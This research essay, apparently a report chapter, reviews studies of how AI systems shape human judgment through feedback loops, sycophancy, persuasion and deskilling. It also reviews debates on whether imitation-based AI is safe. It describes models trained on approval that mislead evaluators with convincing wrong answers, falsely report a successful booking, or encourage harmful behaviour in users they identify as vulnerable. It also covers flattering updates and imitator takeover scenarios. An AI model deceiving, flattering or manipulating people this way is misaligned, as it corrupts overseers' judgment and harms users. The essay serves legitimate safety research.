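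*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested most of the loop in the laboratory. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers labeled 65% of new groups "more sad".

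The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias, its bias was also 3%, but when they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every group sad. A system that always gives its best guess can turn a slight majority into a unanimous one. For example, an imitator that always copied Dana's most likely choice would pick the cheaper supplier every time, even if she chose it only 80% of the time.

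Fifty new people then worked with the biased network. They gave their own answer before seeing the network's, and could then change it. Beforehand, they had called 49.9% of the groups sad. Over 300 trials with the network, their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block, about three-quarters of the way to the network's own rate. This shift is much faster than in the drift example, but few people have firm views about faces they saw for half a second.

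A chain made up only of people showed no such increase. The type of answers and the label both affected how far people moved toward the network. When they were told it was another person, they still moved toward it, but less. In a separate task, people thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

Accurate systems improved people's judgment. When people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, practice with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the changed judgments, so they measured only one round of the feedback loop. They also didn't test how long the changes lasted.

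The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the words people use in speech. ChatGPT used to overuse certain words, such as "delve". *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looked for these words in podcasts, and a later version covers 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation up to April 2026. The study compared each word with others that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release and that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids.

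In science and technology podcasts, use of the word "delve" rose to about 44% above the comparison level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. Repeating the analysis with various false, earlier release dates showed no such rise.

Use of "delve" then fell below its old level, after the media made it famous as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models stopped using it so often. People can evidently cut back sharply on a habit once they notice it. Use of "boast" and "meticulous", which got less attention, remained elevated.

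Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot randomly used one of two words, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, people described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment was short and used harmless words, but it shows that people can absorb an AI system's habits without realizing it.

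*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found that unscripted speech had moved toward some AI-favored words, but only moderately. It notes that many of these words may already have been growing more common, in which case language models amplified a change that people had started. The picture game experiment rules out this explanation for its own results because its words were chosen at random, but the explanation remains possible for some of the words in the podcasts.

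### Writing, opinions and variety

When an imitator learns from a person's written work, her text matters as much as her private habits. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model as they liked. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. However, these participants chose how much to use the model, and those with weak opinions may have used it more.

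A second test, by Abdulhai and colleagues, avoids this problem. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, along with comments from a human expert. The students had revised their essays after reading the comments, and the researchers had three language models revise the same drafts. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made large changes that all went in much the same direction, even when told to make only minimal edits. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. After a "grammar" edit, the conclusion was that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently enough to "truly reap their advantages".

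The drift example depends on a constant error of this kind. An imitator trained on the edited essays would overstate how much students favored self-driving cars.

The writers may change too. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analyzed 1,291 sessions with an opinionated writing assistant. Writers spent less effort recalling ideas and more judging and developing what the assistant offered. The paper cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants changed both the opinions people expressed and their attitudes afterward. If Dana works this way, her orders will increasingly reflect her reactions to the system's ideas, and the next imitator will have fewer examples of ideas she came up with herself.

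When many people use the same system, they may also become more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes several controlled studies. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a language model made essays by different authors less diverse. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another.

Findings from real websites are less reliable. A common method converts each text into a list of numbers and averages the similarity between pairs of texts. An earlier study by Liu used this method, and comments by conservative users of a Reddit forum seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu (2026) reexamined the result in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that it was mostly an effect of length. The original method gives longer comments higher similarity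 scores. The users' comments got shorter until 2022, which lowered their score. The score stopped falling when the comments stopped getting shorter, at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

Replacing every comment with a random one of similar length reproduced 81% of the difference between conservative and liberal users. A similar finding for 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was also an effect of length. Better measures showed that conservative and liberal Reddit users had become more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

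Qiu and colleagues instead measured the range of concepts in people's messages to ChatGPT. They analyzed a year of messages from about 167,000 users and looked for changes when a new version of the model replaced an old one. For moral, political and religious concepts, variety took a downward turn at all three switches they could test, as expected from the loop. But over the whole year, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and don't know what caused the drops.

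### The disappearing baseline

To measure drift, researchers need to compare people's behavior with what it would have been without the AI system. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on unlikely events depends on the same comparison. As more people use AI, it gets harder to estimate how they would have behaved without it.

Records from before people used an AI system are the cleanest evidence of what they thought without its influence. Abdulhai and colleagues could compare human and AI revisions because the essays dated from 2021. But those essays can't show what students would think of today's self-driving cars, and Dana's orders from before the system was introduced can't show what she would have done about a drug that came out last year.

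Another option is to compare users with non-users. Suppose the managers who use the system have shifted by 0.10, and the non-users have shifted by 0.05 because they talk to the users and read their reports. The comparison gives an effect of 0.05, half of the true one. Once every hospital uses the system, there may be no non-users left to compare with, and any who remain are probably unusual in other ways too.

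Yakura and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. It needs comparison words that ChatGPT hasn't affected, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out some influence on those words. They also argue that human language is no longer an independent anchor for training new models. Some new text written entirely by people now shows the models' habits, though researchers had hoped that such text would keep models from degrading as they learned from one another's output.

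Asking Dana to work without the system for a month wouldn't restore the baseline either, because it would show how she works after years of reading its drafts. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* explains that better evidence would require following individual speakers over time, recording how much AI-generated language each one encounters, and tracking how their word choices change. A hospital could do something similar for its managers, but only if it started before they had used the system much.

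Even a perfect baseline would not show which changes in Dana's judgment were mistakes. Some of the difference between Dana and the Dana who never used the system would be real learning, like the improvement that Glickman and Sharot measured with an accurate algorithm. Someone would have to separate the mistakes from the learning, and the hospital would naturally ask Dana, whose judgment is in doubt.

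## Experiments and field studies of AI influence on human judgment

Dana can't reliably tell whether years with the system have improved or harmed her judgment. Experimenters can avoid this problem by testing people on questions with known answers or by randomly assigning them to different AIs. Most participants have been ordinary chatbot users, but some were doctors or paid evaluators, whose position is closer to Dana's.

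### Training a model on approval

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

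The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised the readers' approval by 6 to 9 percentage points and the students' by 14. In one of two versions of the reading task, readers approved 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after. Their overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The students approved 30% of the wrong programs before and 48% after, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The model had learned to write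 tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* attributes much of this to faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the story at all. Under those conditions, a model can earn reward only by sounding right. The critics reran one version of the reading task with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, although they found that its training had also cut short about a third of the problems.

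The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it doesn't undermine the finding that experienced, paid people approved many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right. The faulty set-up may resemble some real jobs. If the purchasing system has no data on a new supplier's reliability, and Dana has no time to check, her approvals will reward a confident argument.

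### Learning whom to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, an assistant tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

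In another task, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behavior. The trained model encouraged those users and gave the other 98% suitable advice. It recognized the 2% from background details, even when the researchers removed the explicit statement that these users were gullible.

Adding standard safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often showed no change. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

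The researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward bad behavior. The experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how common such feedback is. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A system with a single advisor has much more information about that person. It could learn, for example, that the advisor reads the first page of a proposal carefully and never opens the attachments.

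### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

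OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a small group of users had tried it and liked it.

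OpenAI changed several things at once rather than running a controlled experiment, and its account doesn't measure whether the model altered anyone's decisions. But the case does show that a company with plenty of data can miss the problem when it asks the same people the model is pleasing.

Newer models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them in longer conversations. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the sycophancy tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut these rates to 3.1% and 7.4%, but made all eight more likely to fail by being cold or paternalistic. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of such failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

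Newer versions of a model aren't reliably less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 to 1.83 between generations 2.0 and 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy in general to imperfect human feedback, which can lead training to favor agreement over accuracy.

### What agreement does to people

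Sycophancy corrupts a model's human advisor only if it changes what she thinks or does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. Those whose behavior it endorsed rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

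In another experiment, participants who believed the response came from an AI trusted the source less than those who believed it came from a person, but the flattery affected them just as much. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single exchange, so they couldn't say how long the effect lasts. They also compared a flattering AI with a disapproving one, because people tended to read "neutral" responses as approval, so the difference in effect between those two AIs might come partly from criticism making people humbler.

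In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI, while another group got no AI advice. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning.

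Even so, the chat brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made answers slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the AI would drive people further apart. A version with an even stronger slant reduced the convergence, but it still didn't push people further apart than having no AI.

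The two results are compatible because a flattering AI can be worse than a critical one but still better than none. It supplies facts as well as flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect a slant correct for it, and consistent with this, regular AI users' choices converged more. If Dana has learned how much to discount the system's optimism, an update that makes it more optimistic could still mislead her until she notices.

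User approval is a poor guide to whether such an update is an improvement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions about how much to agree with users. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But in experiments with 200 people discussing policy and 198 people writing emails, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. If the hospital used Dana's monthly ratings to decide which version to keep, it might well discard the most accurate one.

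Neither of the deliberately sycophantic versions scored higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more slanted AI less useful. The pressure to flatter users for their approval may therefore level off well before flattery becomes constant. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, but with only about 50 people per version, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

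Severe cases seem to be rare in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It found evidence that the AI had actually distorted a user's beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and a user's actions in 0.018%. At a hundred million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean 48,000 cases. The analysis covers consumers, not advisors whose choices control a system, and it can't detect slow changes that nobody mentions in the conversation.

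### Judging a proposal instead of choosing

In ordinary use, the purchasing system shows Dana a draft order and she approves or changes it. Reviewing a draft is easier than writing an order from scratch, but it exposes her to two biases. Anchoring is the pull that a first number or suggestion has on a later judgment. If the draft is for 400 boxes, she may settle on 380 when she would have ordered 250 on her own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without enough checking.

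Wen and colleagues' reading task gives an idea of how often people approve a bad proposal. Even before RLHF, readers accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. The study doesn't show how much of this came from the model's argument, because no group answered the questions without seeing one. Unaided readers would also have had to guess, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far too much to read properly in three minutes.

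Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated a leaning before seeing any advice, and Glickman and Sharot's participants answered the question about faces before seeing the network's answer. Dana usually sees the draft first, so she may never form her own opinion to compare it with. Both experiments could therefore understate how much a proposal influences people in ordinary deferral.

People can also fail to notice that a recorded choice isn't theirs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain the choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called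 Lucifer a planet.

Some people may have noticed a swap and kept quiet, because nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterward although they hadn't objected to any of their own swaps. The responses were also unfamiliar texts that mattered little to the participants, so Dana would probably be quicker to notice a change of supplier on a million-dollar order, though she might not be on the fortieth glove order of the month.

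Wu then tested whether developers would notice bad feedback by swapping some of the preference labels used to train reward models. In the smaller of two models, swapping 10% of the labels lowered the usual accuracy score by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu swapped half of the labels, which removes all the information from them, picking the response with the highest predicted reward worked no better than picking at random. Yet the reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a hospital that watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

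### Persuasion in conversation

Training on approval may produce persuasion by accident, but researchers have also studied deliberate persuasion by AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most, an AI or a human tried to change a participant's opinion on a British policy question. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

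The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, didn't significantly improve their results.

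The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it delivered. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This fits an earlier trial, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which found that giving information was the most effective strategy.

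Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. This is worrying for an advisor who reads briefings. A purchasing proposal might easily contain 40 figures. If Dana checks three of them, she may feel well informed whether the other 37 are right or wrong.

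Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A separate experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. Four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision.

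Because the effect faded, one persuasive proposal is unlikely to change Dana's judgment permanently. However, she reads the system's proposals every day, and the study didn't test repeated conversations on the same subject over months. Even a temporary change can have lasting effects if she signs a ten-year contract that afternoon. The participants were online survey volunteers who weren't told whether they were talking to an AI and had no professional responsibility for the answer.

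### Losing practice

An advisor's judgment can also get worse without persuasion. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors find growths in the colon without AI after they have begun using it. It compares 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from afterward.

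The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site, the rate fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Doctors were finding adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients. The drop remained significant in an analysis that also adjusted for patients' age and sex.

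Because this was an observational study, something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centers started using AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The later unassisted patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, reports that detection fell at every center, but by very different amounts. Doctors found cancer in 0.8% of the earlier patients and 1.2% of the later ones, but there were only 14 cancers in total, too few to conclude much.

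Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have searched less carefully because they were used to a machine pointing things out, and a reminder might be enough to fix that. A hospital would need to know whether skill had been lost, because rebuilding it takes practice.

The result matters more for delegation than for most uses of AI. A doctor whose AI is always on may never need the lost skill, but a delegating system's advisor has to make the hardest decisions without its help. If Dana's error rate on such orders rose from 10% to 12%, the system would record the extra mistakes as guidance and might repeat them.

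### A trained, paid and forewarned advisor

None of these studies tested advisors who were trained for the job, paid to be accurate, warned that the system might mislead them, and observed over months of working with it. Each study met only some of these conditions.

Training and pay aren't enough to protect people's judgment. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience, practiced on warm-up examples and earned more for being right, yet they still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. The colonoscopy doctors were professionals with patients at stake. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only a few minutes for each case, whereas Dana can phone a supplier, ask a colleague or wait a day, and she eventually finds out whether the drugs arrived.

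There is less evidence on warnings. Cheng and colleagues told some people that they were reading an AI's response, but not that it was designed to flatter them. The regular users in Conlon and Schwardmann's study may have learned to expect a slant, which suggests that a specific warning could help. It would help Dana less with false claims if she is as bad at spotting them as Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were. A warning that makes her suspicious of everything would also lead her to refuse good orders.

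An advisor who works with one system for years also faces risks that these experiments barely test. The system can adapt to her, as Williams and colleagues' model adapted to its vulnerable users. Small influences may add up, and she may lose practice at making her own judgments. A professional who has been warned would probably resist influence more than an online volunteer on matters she can check, such as a price, but there is much less reason to expect this when she can't check, as with whether a supplier will still be reliable in five years.

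A hospital could measure some of this itself. Before switching to a new version of the system, it could add proposals with known faults to Dana's queue, count how many she approved, and block those orders before they went out. Repeating the test after the switch, using faults that were about as hard to spot, would show whether she had started to miss more of them. The hospital would have to find the faults without the system's help, and it couldn't use this test for questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

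## The argument that such a system is only as safe as its human

Planting faulty proposals in Dana's queue shows how reliable she is on proposals like those. A common criticism of deferring and imitating designs is that their human will sooner or later face something that no test resembled. The argument has four steps:

1. The system does roughly what its human would do or endorse.
2. People decide badly in unfamiliar situations, under pressure, with great power, or when a skilled persuader is working on them.
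3. Putting the system to use creates exactly these conditions.
4. The system therefore inherits the person's failures.

The conclusion also holds only if the system keeps following the person once conditions have turned bad. An imitator that learned from orders Dana placed on quiet mornings might keep ordering as she does when calm, even during an epidemic. But if she skips the safety check in the records whenever an email is marked urgent, an accurate imitator will skip it too, and a supplier could exploit this by marking every email urgent.

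### Does the system do what its human would do?

A pure imitator that works as intended is only as safe as the human it imitates. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the hopeful version of this argument, in which an agent that imitates aligned behavior well enough should be aligned too. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on unlikely events is a related mathematical result.

A system that learns from feedback can follow its human even when it has the information to do better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) warns that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a superhuman model with a human supervisor might simply imitate the supervisor. Suppose Dana wrongly believes that two kinds of pump tubing are interchangeable. The system has manuals showing that they aren't, but it may still learn to propose the orders she approves.

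Kosoy's delegating agent fits the description less well, since it can do much better than its advisor.

With a language model, it is unclear which human the system's safety depends on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that such a model learns to continue text by every kind of writer, and that the prompt affects which kind of person it imitates, who may not be kind. Nobody can foresee every prompt, so a hospital that adapted a language model to Dana's orders might find that it imitates Dana on most days but someone else when a supplier sends something very odd.

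Leading language models also aren't pure imitators. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* describes them as reward-seeking agents that a KL constraint keeps close to a model that only predicts text. This constraint becomes unreliable in advanced agents, so an argument about faithful imitation doesn't automatically apply to these models.

### Where human judgment fails

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, uses the phrase "human safety problems" for weaknesses that people may share with AI systems. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and attackers can construct adversarial examples, which look normal but produce absurd outputs. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of such problems. He suspects that human values make sense only in a small range of possible situations and produce more or less random answers outside it.

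One of his examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does it help to save it first, if nobody plans to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game? People's instincts developed in a world without such creatures. Always refusing to shut the game down isn't a safe default either, because keeping it running could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

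In 2018, Dai described two problems he thought AI safety researchers were neglecting. One was that an AI system trying to help could unintentionally corrupt people's values. It might give them power faster than their moral development could keep up, or invent pleasures much harder to resist than social media. It might also find a persuasive argument for a false conclusion because someone asked for its best argument.

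Suppose Dana asks the system for the best case for no longer stocking an expensive drug for a rare disease. The system drafts 1,000 arguments and shows her the one it predicts she will find most convincing. If 1% of the drafts contain a mistake she would find irresistible, there are about ten such drafts, and the system will probably show her one of them. This can happen without any intent to deceive her, because selecting the most convincing argument also favors mistakes she is likely to miss.

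The other problem Dai raised was deliberate corruption by AI systems that serve somebody else. He expected attackers to have the advantage, because an AI system can easily check whether a person has accepted a claim and so learn to persuade by trial and error. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. Dana could refuse all outside contact, but then she would stop learning. Dai also thought that people with simple goals would have an advantage. A supplier who only wants to sell more gloves has less to protect than a manager who is weighing patients, budgets and staff and isn't sure how to rank them.

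Rohin Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. People can reason explicitly, and this has worked well in environments very different from the ones they evolved in, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to its training data. Dai replied that arguments can be adversarial examples too, and that people already use them on each other, as in cults and conspiracy theories. Instinct and explicit reasoning check each other, but both can be wrong in the same direction. Shah said he agreed on balance.

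Christiano also accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, though he thought he could contribute more by working on other problems. Kosoy regarded such failures as a special case of her corrupt states. The dispute was therefore mostly about how serious and urgent the problem is. The persuasion trials give direct evidence that skilled persuaders can change people's opinions. The claim about great power relies more on historical evidence, because researchers can't give people control of a country as an experiment.

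The third step, that using the system creates the bad conditions, holds almost by design for systems that defer, because they send their advisor the unfamiliar cases. Suppose 2% of the hospital's orders are unusual, and Dana gets 1% of routine orders and 20% of unusual ones wrong. When she handled every order, her overall error rate was 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. Once the system takes over the routine orders, she sees only the unusual ones, and her error rate would be 20%. Having more time for each order may lower that rate, but her old error rate is a poor predictor of her new one.

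An imitator creates these conditions when somebody gives it work that its demonstrator never did. Dana has bought supplies for only one hospital. If a hospital chain lets her imitator negotiate for all its hospitals, there are no records of how she behaves with that much bargaining power.

### Can advisors learn to be cautious?

Shah hoped that training the people who supervise AI systems could remove many of these problems, since this would make the technical work much easier. He suggested gradually expanding what a system does, with supervisors who are very averse to risk and think for a long time before approving anything with a large impact. For example, Dana could have a rule never to sign an irreversible contract on the day she first sees it, and she could refuse any order she can't explain to a colleague.

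Dai doubted that training would be enough. The power to control what everyone's AI systems may do could itself corrupt the supervisors who hold it. A cautious system that waits for slow approvals may also lose out to a competitor's system that doesn't.

Even asking for approval can be risky. Dai compared a human supervisor to a badly designed AI system that was full of security holes and had passed tests on only a narrow range of inputs. A system much more powerful than its supervisor would have to break each dangerous question into smaller ones that she could safely answer, then work out how she would have answered the original question. If it did this badly, it could corrupt her or draw the wrong conclusion from her answers.

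Christiano pointed out that in his own approach, some people train the system to behave well and others use it to get what they want. Designers can select and train the first group, but they can't replace the users with experts. The hospital can teach Dana to be careful, for example, but the system also serves surgeons, patients and a board, and their wishes may be just as easy to corrupt.

Training probably helps most when danger is easy to recognize, which isn't true of the slanted briefings.

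### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter make the opposing case in a paper published in AI Magazine in November 2025. They consider some kinds of AI very dangerous, especially agents that plan over the long term, but argue that imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person on both counts. Training a system to be indistinguishable from people therefore pushes it toward safe behavior.

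One reader who agreed with the conclusion objected that this argument confuses ability with desire. Nobody has taken control of the world because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what a person would do with the chance. He thought imitators were likely to be safe because they wouldn't be extremely powerful, but he considered their limited power a poor thing to rely on in the long run.

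Another reader defended the paper, arguing that a person who receives $10 million has little reason to take big risks to get $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. The critic replied that many people would take the $10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could get away with it. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would.

The objection weakens the point about control but leaves the point about extinction largely intact, since few people want everyone, including their own families, to die. However, many serious harms fall short of extinction. People have embezzled money, poisoned rivers and started wars, so an imitator could do any of these things and still be a good imitation. The point about extinction gives a hospital little assurance that an imitator won't bankrupt it, because doing so is well within the range of normal human conduct.

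Most of the paper rebuts six arguments that imitators are dangerous. Several of the arguments concern a hidden program inside the imitator that takes over its behavior. Two of the rebuttals also help in thinking about a person who has been misused or changed.

The "character destiny" argument comes from a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, who considers it plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In it, an imitator of human text infers that its recent actions belong to a story about the birth of a superintelligent AI, and it continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely to happen by default, because the true explanation of the data is that people wrote it. They concede that someone could set it up on purpose, but the imitator would then produce what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the real world. The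 story would contain a broad strategy at most, even if somebody connected each of the character's actions to the internet.

This is a good reply to concerns about world domination, but it is much less helpful against ordinary misuse, where the attacker needs only what the imitated person can already do. For example, a fraudster who feeds Dana's imitator a fake emergency only needs it to approve a payment, which Dana does every day.

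In his "rational subroutine" argument, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that an imitator able to simulate people's planning must contain a planning routine, which might find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine has to be given a goal, a set of possible actions and an account of their effects, and that its output is only a plan in the computer's memory. To predict what Dana will buy, for example, the imitator might work out how a salesman would deceive her, but no part of the system would send the salesman's emails.

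That barrier keeps the imitator from acting on plans it merely simulates, but not from acting on Dana's own plans, since carrying those out is its job. If a corrupted Dana would plan to move all of the hospital's business to one supplier, a faithful imitator of her would move it.

### An imitator without human limits

David Krueger, an AI researcher, worried about a different failure, in which the imitator copies human planning without the limits that keep it harmless. In his 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, he reasons that people plan, so a good model of their decisions should contain a planning process. The model won't be exactly right. A person might look only a limited distance ahead, or care only up to a point about getting more of something, and the imitator might learn to plan without these limits.

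Suppose Dana never plans beyond the current budget year. Sending one-sided memos for a month would make the hospital's staff easier to deal with, but she would lose 1 unit of value up front and then gain 0.5 a year. Over one year the net value is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so she wouldn't do it. Over ten years it is 5 − 1 = 4. An imitator that had learned how she plans but not her one-year limit would send the memos, perhaps to Dana as well. It would have acquired an influence incentive even though its training loss contained none.

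Cohen and Hutter treat this as the "simplicity of optimality" argument, which is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". Their main reply is that the imitator has to fit all of its data. People constantly pass up chances to gain power, so a model of them as unlimited planners makes bad predictions. A model in which people act like people in most situations but plan perfectly in a few would be oddly complicated. If a small change to a wrong model would improve its predictions, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

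In the hospital, this depends on the records. If Dana had several chances to send such memos and never did, each one makes the unlimited-planner model less credible. If no such chance arose, both models fit the records equally well, and the simpler one may be judged more probable.

When Cohen made a similar reply in an earlier discussion, Krueger called it a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was. Krueger was thinking of neural networks, which he pictured as learning through sudden insights. A network might first learn that people plan, and only later that their planning is limited and relies on rules of thumb. In between, it could be a dangerous planner. Cohen was reasoning about an ideal Bayesian predictor, which would almost immediately rule out the hypothesis that people plan without limits.

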